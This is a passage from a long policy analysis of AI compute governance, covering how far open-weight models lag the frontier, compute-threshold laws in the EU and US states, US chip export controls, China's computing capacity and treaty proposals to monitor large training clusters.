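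The memo also predicted that customers would leave, but Anthropic has added more than $65 billion of annualised revenue since May 2025. The memo was partly right about usage, though. Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled in late March 2026.

Early in 2025, the press reported that researchers at Stanford University and the University of Washington had built a reasoning model for under $50. They had taken Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and trained it further on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. This training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about $14 of computing at $2 an hour per chip. The resulting model beat o1-preview on some competition mathematics. But if Qwen2.5-32B was trained on the same 18 trillion tokens as the larger model in its family, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or around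 $8 million of computing. The $50 covered only the further training, not the development of the Alibaba and Google models it relied on.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* appeared in July 2026, the day after K3's release, and relied largely on programming tests and a general popularity ranking. The government hacking tests came out six days later. The article also contrasted K3 with a May estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Amodei's estimate has held up quite well. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matched the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier.

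### Whether the lag is shrinking

The best case for a shrinking lag comes from Cloutier and colleagues. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. The lag roughly halves with each era, from about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 for o1-preview and 4.8 for Claude Opus 4.5. But three points make a weak trend, and the last one depends on the choice of model. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the study's own tests.

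Hacking tests by the British government support the same conclusion. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag was about four months on separate short tasks and nearly seven on long, multi-step attacks. The comparison excludes the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, which open models had yet to match.

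General measures of the lag show little change. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. In 2026, K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag varies from release to release, so a trend line through these numbers would be almost no help in predicting the lag in 2027.

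Some people extend recent trends to predict when the gap will close. A technology executive told NDTV that it had gone from ten months to four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models trail by 4.4 months on the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would draw level in the summer of 2027. Mozilla favours open software, but its arithmetic is sound. The projection is weak because it assumes that two rates measured over a short and unusual period will last. In scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's.

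Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), written six months before that date, extrapolated a single index until open models' lag behind the frontier reached zero. The article was partly a joke, and it also showed that the average lag across 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

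## Laws that use training compute as a threshold

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most capable AI models. All three apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of that amount, and the model came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Whether the laws still cover dangerous models depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls.

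### The argument for compute thresholds

The argument runs as follows:

1. A model needs a large amount of training compute to become dangerous.
2. Few companies can afford that much.
3. Developers and regulators can count the compute before a model's release.
4. A law can therefore place duties on those few companies and leave everyone else alone.

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the most detailed defence in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They support the first premise with scaling laws. More training compute lowers a model's errors in predicting text, lower errors tend to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if people misuse it or it pursues the wrong goals. They accept that each link is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors in the links were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

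On the second premise, they estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price for chips. Denain and Wu estimate $225 million under their middle assumptions. Most companies and universities could not afford either sum. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the few companies able to do frontier runs do so only once or twice a year, so a regulator would have few runs to inspect.

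The third premise holds better for compute than for the alternatives. A developer can estimate a training run's total compute from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to plan the run. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the code or the data. Capabilities, by contrast, often become clear only after training, or even after release.

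Heim and Koessler also argue that a threshold is hard to evade, because with the same algorithms, a developer who uses less compute gets a worse model.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, disputed the first premise in 2024. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler also expected the relation to change, but gradually.

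### What each law sets

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can change the figure as technology develops.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers training models above it had to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

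California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) kept the order's figure and added a revenue test. According to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

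New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended version uses California's $500 million revenue test instead. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), still sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations.

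Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same two numbers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028.

| Law | Model threshold | Company test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | Revoked in 2025 |
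| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |

All three states apply the revenue test in addition to the compute threshold, so a company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties under these laws if every model it trains stays below 10²⁶ operations.

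### How fast a fixed threshold decays

If algorithms improve by a constant factor each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability is:

FLOP needed after t years = FLOP needed today ÷ (yearly factor)^t

The table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The threefold rate is the usual estimate for pretraining, and the sixfold rate comes from Ho and colleagues. The costs start from $225 million and assume that a dollar buys 49% more computing each year.

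| Years later | At 3-fold a year | At 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ ($50 million) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ ($25 million) |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ ($11 million) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ ($2.8 million) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ ($2.5 million) | 4.6 × 10²³ ($310,000) |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ ($130,000) | 1.3 × 10²² ($4,000) |

The US order introduced the 10²⁶ figure roughly three years ago. Even at the slower rate, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train in October 2023 needed 3.7 × 10²⁴ in October 2026. That is about the size of the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 and is below the EU's threshold.

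The first two premises therefore hold only for new capabilities. It still takes a rich company to do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a smaller one can soon build a model that would once have needed that much compute. The table probably overstates how quickly followers catch up on real work, since they tend to do better on public benchmarks than on private tests. However, it leaves out the faster catch-up estimates. MIRI's median of 16-fold a year would lower the three-year figure to 2.4 × 10²² FLOP.

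The decay matters less if a capability stops being dangerous as it spreads. For example, software companies can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Heim and Koessler count such adaptation as a reason to raise a threshold, along with evidence that models of a given size are fairly harmless.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Thresholds can also miss the newest capabilities. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is also below that figure.

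Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer under the state laws, because one model above the threshold is enough to qualify, and Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. But most of the duties apply to individual models. SB 53 requires the company to publish a report for each new frontier model and to report critical incidents that involve frontier models. For other models, the law only encourages incident reports. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be exempt from both requirements, even if it advanced the state of the art.

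The practical loss is small for now because, according to SB 53's own findings, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. It will be larger when a developer does not want to publish.

Nesov's guesses also put the compute needed to match the strongest models close to the threshold. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov estimates that methods developed in 2026 make pretraining about three times more efficient, so a new model as good as Fable 5.0 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the laws cover only models above that number. backslashN worried that this is bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter replied that covert projects would be easier than the designers of one such plan had assumed.

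The disclosure also weakens the third premise, because outsiders had guessed too high. Only someone with the developer's or cloud company's records can easily verify training compute. The three state laws don't require developers to include it in their public reports, so the public can't check which models a law covers.

### What counts towards the total

Compute used for **experiments** doesn't count toward the thresholds. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the same model. The EU Act's recital 111 includes activities intended to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Neither mentions the experiments used to develop the training method, although final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If OpenAI's experiments counted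 in that proportion, a model whose final run used 10²⁵ FLOP would have a total of 10²⁶. But a company would have no obvious way to assign a general experiment to one model.

Compute used for **reinforcement learning** counts toward the threshold in all three states. Heim and Koessler advised against counting it because scaling laws describe pretraining, because later training usually took about 1% as much compute, and because regulators would have to re-measure every modified version. The second reason has weakened. DeepSeek's extra training for R1 took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3, and developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since. Heim and Koessler's worry about modified versions was reasonable, but SB 53 partly deals with it by defining a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself used. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's large model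 is therefore probably exempt.

Compute used for later changes counts toward the threshold, so a series of updates can push a model over it. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then improves it twice, using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each time. The original and the first update are below the threshold, but the second update brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and makes the model a frontier model. The company could avoid this by starting a new model.

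When a developer distils a model by training it on a stronger model's answers, the laws count the compute used to train the new model but not the stronger one. The EU's mention of synthetic data makes almost no difference, because generating the answers takes little compute. Each token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter in use, so the 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a ten-thousandth of V3's training run.

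The first version of New York's act also covered models that a developer had made by distilling a frontier model, if their compute cost more than $5 million, which buys about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That clause, which the amended act dropped, was probably the best answer to distillation in any of these laws.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing laws and finds that none attaches a duty to **inference** compute, the compute a model uses while answering. More of it can make a model more capable. In the British hacking tests, the best models managed tasks about seven times as long when testers raised the token limit, with no extra training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a method of combining many attempts that brought a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 level with OpenAI's o3-mini. Heim and Koessler's claim that thresholds are hard to evade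 therefore holds for a developer who trains from scratch with fixed algorithms, but not for one who can distil, reuse parts of an existing model or use more inference compute.

### Lowering, raising or indexing the threshold

*The Closing Window* argues that governments must lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Epoch AI points out that more models pass a fixed threshold each year, so governments must either regulate a large number of models or raise the threshold. Both are right, because the threshold is meant to cover models that pose a fixed level of danger, which take less compute to train each year, and also the leading companies, whose training runs are getting bigger.

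*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives similar projections for 10²⁶: a handful of models now, about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Such forecasts rely on outside estimates of training compute, so Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they may be too high. Opponents of the Illinois bill similarly complained that its definition of "frontier" could cover more companies than lawmakers intended (WTTW, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

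A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of newly covered models roughly steady. If the law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, Kumar and Manning expect it to add only 14 to 16 models a year. That suits a law about the frontier, but the law would stop covering models with a dangerous capability once the largest run used more than ten times their compute. The legislature acknowledges this problem in the findings of SB 53, where it says that models behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks and may need another law.

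Indexing would lower the threshold automatically to match algorithmic progress:

threshold in year t = 10²⁶ ÷ (yearly factor)^t

Nobody knows by what factor the threshold should fall each year. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year, so after three years the threshold could be anywhere from 10²⁶ down to 8 × 10²⁰. A legislature could pick threefold as a cautious compromise, which would still be better than a fixed threshold if the aim is to cover a fixed level of danger. But the law would soon reach companies and universities with small budgets. New York already exempts accredited universities in the state that are doing academic research.

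Lowering the threshold also stops working eventually. *The Closing Window* describes an extreme case in which a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that averages 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second does about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. Memory limits aside, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would come within that card's reach after about ten years if the required compute fell threefold a year, or about six years if it fell sixfold.

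### Tests based on money

A revenue test is simple, and algorithmic progress doesn't erode it. It also exempts small companies, so it works well with a lower compute threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised SB 53's revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was under discussion.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build, however. DeepSeek's theoretical revenue in early 2025 was about $205 million a year, and its actual revenue was much lower. Unless its parent hedge fund's revenue made up the difference, DeepSeek would have fallen below the $500 million threshold even though its models rivalled the best American ones.

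A test based on research spending would count the experiments that compute thresholds ignore. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists spending more than $500 million a year on AI research and development among its criteria, along with AI revenue, money raised, company valuation, number of staff and training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI spent about ten times the $500 million threshold on research compute alone in 2024. DeepSeek might be close to the threshold, since by SemiAnalysis's figures the servers owned by DeepSeek and its parent depreciated by roughly $500 million a year.

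Spending is harder to verify than revenue, because a company has some freedom in what it calls research and can move costs between subsidiaries. A spending threshold also identifies companies rather than models, so the regulator still has to decide which models need attention. And it would miss a company that cheaply matches a competitor's dangerous capability, which becomes more common as costs fall.

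Dollar limits on a single model become outdated faster than limits set at a fixed number of FLOP. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered some fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million at market prices, and would have raised that figure with inflation, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year and algorithms improve threefold a year, the effective compute available for $10 million grows about 4.5-fold a year.

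### Capability tests and the first filter

Testing models for dangerous abilities is the most direct approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

Tests come too late, though, to help a developer decide whether to guard a model against theft during training. Their results depend on who chooses the tests, as the conflicting results from CAISI and DeepSeek for V4 Pro showed. A regulator that can't test every model also needs some way to choose which to test.

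Heim and Koessler's main reply to Hooker is that a compute threshold should only pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations then determine what the developer has to do, and the developer can drop precautions that prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute can trigger scrutiny but shouldn't settle high-stakes decisions. Other fields use thresholds this way. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a large platform isn't necessarily harmful.

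This answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because an unnecessary notification is a small burden, but it is a poor answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to run the more precise tests that could correct the mistake. A threshold used as a first filter should therefore be set too low rather than too high.

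The American thresholds are too high. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing stricter duties with higher thresholds, but the EU requires more of developers than SB 53 does and starts at a tenth of the compute. If the state laws are mainly a way to collect information, they could set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations or lower for the basic reports and keep the revenue test for the expensive duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy and treats the choice of which companies to cover as still open.

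Another possible filter is pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on it, and pass each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss is a more direct indicator of capability than compute is, and it automatically reflects improvements in pretraining. But it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 showed. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but said it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that developers could game it.

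### Reviews by the regulators

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert review that preceded SB 53, recommended combining compute with other measures. It also advised lawmakers to build in ways to change the thresholds and, if necessary, replace the measure itself.

SB 53 only partly follows that advice. According to the Assembly's analysis, an earlier version let the Attorney General adjust the definition, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the California Department of Technology must send the legislature any recommended changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until 1 June 2026.

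The criteria that the law gives the department favour a compute threshold. Developers should be able to know before training whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. A capability test would do badly on all three. Research spending would do well on the first, at least for a company with a fixed budget, but badly on the last. Keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ operations would be easiest, but the department is also meant to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, and several frontier models were trained with less compute than that.

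The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for state-set standards that all AI companies must follow, independent testing throughout training and release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature applied the standards to literally all AI companies, the basic duties would no longer depend on training compute.

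New York and Illinois will take longer. New York's first report with recommended updates is due in January 2028, two years after a senator introduced the amended text. In those two years, the compute needed for a fixed capability will have fallen about 9-fold at the slower rate, or 36-fold at the faster one. Illinois's first report is due a year after New York's. In both states, as in California, the legislature will then have to pass another law to change the threshold.

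## Chip export controls and the time they buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, writes the rules. Like laws with compute thresholds, the controls are based on the assumption that powerful AI takes more computing power than most developers can get.

### Prevention and delay

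Supporters make two claims for the controls. The first is that they prevent a rival from reaching a given capability at all, because it can't get enough chips. The second is that they delay the rival and leave it with too few chips to use the capability widely once it gets there.

Falling costs mainly undermine prevention. If the compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks every year, a rival's existing chips will eventually be enough. Falling costs shorten the delay too, but don't remove it. Roughly:

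delay in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute needed × yearly growth in rival's compute)

Suppose that when the leader first reaches the capability, the rival can put a tenth as much compute into a training run as the leader did, and that without controls its compute doubles every year. With controls, it starts with half that amount and gets no more. The yearly factors are the usual pretraining estimate, the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and MIRI's median for catch-up.

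| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay without controls | Delay with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 months | 33 months |
| 6-fold | 11 months | 20 months |
| 16-fold | 8 months | 13 months |

In this example, the controls buy about a year and a half at the slowest catch-up rate and five months at the fastest. The policy is worth much less if catching up is easy, and nobody knows that rate well.

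The limit on use holds up better. A country with a fourteenth of the chips can run a fourteenth as many copies of an equally good model, however little compute each copy needs. That matters much more for an economy or an army that wants millions of copies than for a hacking group that needs a few.

### The argument from DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, critics cited it as proof that the export controls had failed, and some called the controls counterproductive. Kahn quotes Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who argued that scarce chips had pushed Chinese researchers to invent more efficient methods.

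One reply is that DeepSeek already had its chips. The company said it had 10,000 A100s, which it got before the United States restricted them. It trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The H800 matched the H100's peak speed but had slower links between chips. The United States barred H800 sales to China in October 2023. V3 is therefore decent evidence that the 2022 rules were weak, but little evidence about the stricter 2023 rules.

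Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had secretly acquired 50,000 H100s. Kahn notes that, if so, the problem was enforcement. SemiAnalysis also counted about 50,000 chips, but its total covered the H100's whole generation, including weaker versions that Nvidia could legally sell in China.

A second reply is that controls take years to have much effect, because a ban stops new purchases but leaves existing chips running. Suppose two companies each own 10,000 chips when a ban begins, and one doubles its stock every year while the other can buy nothing. The first company would have twice as many chips as the second after one year and eight times as many after three. DeepSeek released V3 only 14 months after the H800 ban.

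The third reply is that developers need chips for more than final training runs. V3's final run used 2,048 chips for two months, but developers spend far more on experiments and also have to serve users. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, said on a podcast that any company would prefer more compute for training, for experiments and for sampling a model many times. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked computing power, which fits that view.

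Together these replies refute the claim that DeepSeek proved the controls useless, but they don't show that the controls work. The policy could become impossible to disprove if supporters credit the controls when China falls behind and say they need more time when it keeps up. A fairer test is whether China's lag widened as its old chips aged. General measures of the lag showed no clear widening through 2026, nearly four years after the first rules. That should count against the controls as they stood, although Chinese companies were also renting restricted chips abroad.

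DeepSeek's methods are weak evidence that the controls backfired, because DeepSeek published them and American companies could use them on many more chips. A stronger argument is that the controls create customers for Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. When they can't, they can still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost, and every developer that does so helps to improve that software.

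### Renting chips outside China

From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to another country. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But Chinese developers could still rent chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to one case, first reported by the New York Times, in which a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

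A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this arrangement. BIS (2026) presented it as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China. The cutoff is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles.

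An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the cutoff is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster was 2.7 times as large. At 25% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take a year to do 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. A Chinese developer could in principle train a model with that much compute without exceeding the cutoff, but it would finish long after its competitors.

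The cutoff applies to one data centre, or to several that share work over a network. A company that rented 500 chips at each of 50 unconnected sites would therefore seem to stay within the rule. It couldn't train one large model that way, but it could run many experiments and serve a lot of customers.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is an American company. It formally repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including the category that would have restricted exports of model weights. Chip controls don't stop anyone from obtaining a strong model's weights, and someone who has the weights doesn't need the compute to train the model.

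Policy had loosened earlier in the year. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the US government reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, rather than presuming it will refuse them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Licensing exports on that scale could therefore outweigh years of careful enforcement elsewhere.

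### How much computing China has

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, owns one of the country's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images by counting the cooling units on the roofs, calculating how much heat they could remove, and inferring how much power the computers could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside.

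Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the estimated range, Horinger would be much smaller. Epoch AI puts the site's cost so far at $6.4 billion and projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

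Whether a 7% share is too small for a training run depends on the size of the run. The table assumes that a whole site is used to train one model at 25% of peak speed. The last two run sizes are Vladimir Nesov's guesses.

| Training run | FLOP | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 days | 3 hours |
| Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 2 months | 4 days |
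| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 months | 12 days |
| Anthropic's next large run | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 years | 2 months |

Horinger could train a model as large as most of 2026's Claude models in about two months, if Huawei removed the site's other customers and its own chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's. The site couldn't sensibly attempt the largest run. Chip scarcity therefore limits China mainly in training the very largest models, and in how many experiments and users it can support.

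DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each chip is worth about half an H100, so DeepSeek's cluster would have the computing power of about 78,000 H100s, nearly as much as all of Horinger today.

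The gap in national supply is larger than the gap between single sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's count. That is nearly three times the computing power of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March.

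High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, is one of Huawei's main bottlenecks. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory for 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

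The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, claiming that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's output. That doesn't fit Somala and Bye's estimate of a 25-fold gap. If they are right, a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to about four times Nvidia's current output, so Nvidia would have to grow more than fourfold to stay ahead. Huawei is very unlikely to grow a hundredfold, so the conclusion that it won't catch up soon still looks right.

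### What Chinese developers expect

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but the interval could stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with its plans cited by The Business Times. This is the most direct evidence so far that renting abroad mattered, but it is a worst-case forecast by unnamed people, made when the rule had been in force for only a week.

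Doubling the time between releases would less than double Moonshot's average lag behind the frontier. If each new model arrives 64 days behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and falls further behind until the next release, Moonshot would be about five months behind on average with six months between releases, and about eight with twelve. On these assumptions, losing overseas chips would add about three months to the lag. The lag would grow more if the chip shortage also made each model weaker.

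Z.ai's troubles are harder to attribute to chips. The company planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. The chip rule took effect too late to explain much of that delay, though it may push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size. If that is true, it lends some support to Zhang's point about scarcity and efficiency.

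Safeguards against distillation also do limited good if only some companies have them and followers can learn from another company's model that is nearly as strong. Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

### Agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters

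Some proposals would extend compute limits to every country by treaty, with inspectors monitoring large clusters to check that nobody trains a model above an agreed size. One version, discussed on LessWrong as Plan A, would also require signatories to publish their algorithmic advances. In backslashN's account, publication would be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit the new methods.

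Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10²⁶ FLOP makes that harder to believe. A hidden project with a year to do 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 12,800 H100s running at 25% of peak. That is under a sixth of Horinger, and the chips alone would draw about 9 megawatts. At 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Nesov's earlier guess for Opus 4, the project would need about 38,000 H100s.

Algorithmic progress then reduces the number of chips needed. After three years, the same capability would take about 475 chips if that number falls threefold each year, and about 60 if it falls sixfold. Cottier and Bye could study Horinger from space because it has rows of cooling towers, but 60 chips would fit in an ordinary server room.

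Nesov replied that the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP with the newest methods. A hidden project would also need compute for experiments. If its final run took only 10% of its research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, it would need about 128,000 chips for the year, which is much harder to hide. But Plan A weakens this protection because, under its publication rule, the hidden project would get the results of everyone else's experiments. The designers probably have to choose between sharing methods and keeping the compute needed to cheat high.

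Another commenter in the thread concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as its designers had hoped. That seems right, and if so, the agreement, though based on monitoring, would be a way to gain time, like the chip controls.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes limits on pretraining loss that each laboratory would adopt individually. Measuring loss can show whether a cooperating company is keeping its promise, but it doesn't help with a project that hides its chips, because that project will hide its loss too.

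### Limiting research compute

Karthik Tadepalli argues for limiting research compute rather than the size of individual training runs. His argument follows from a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. A freeze on research compute would therefore reduce, but not cancel, the speed-up from more productive researchers.

Holding progress at today's pace would take much stricter limits:

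share of today's research compute allowed = (gain in researchers' productivity)^(−0.55 ÷ 0.45)

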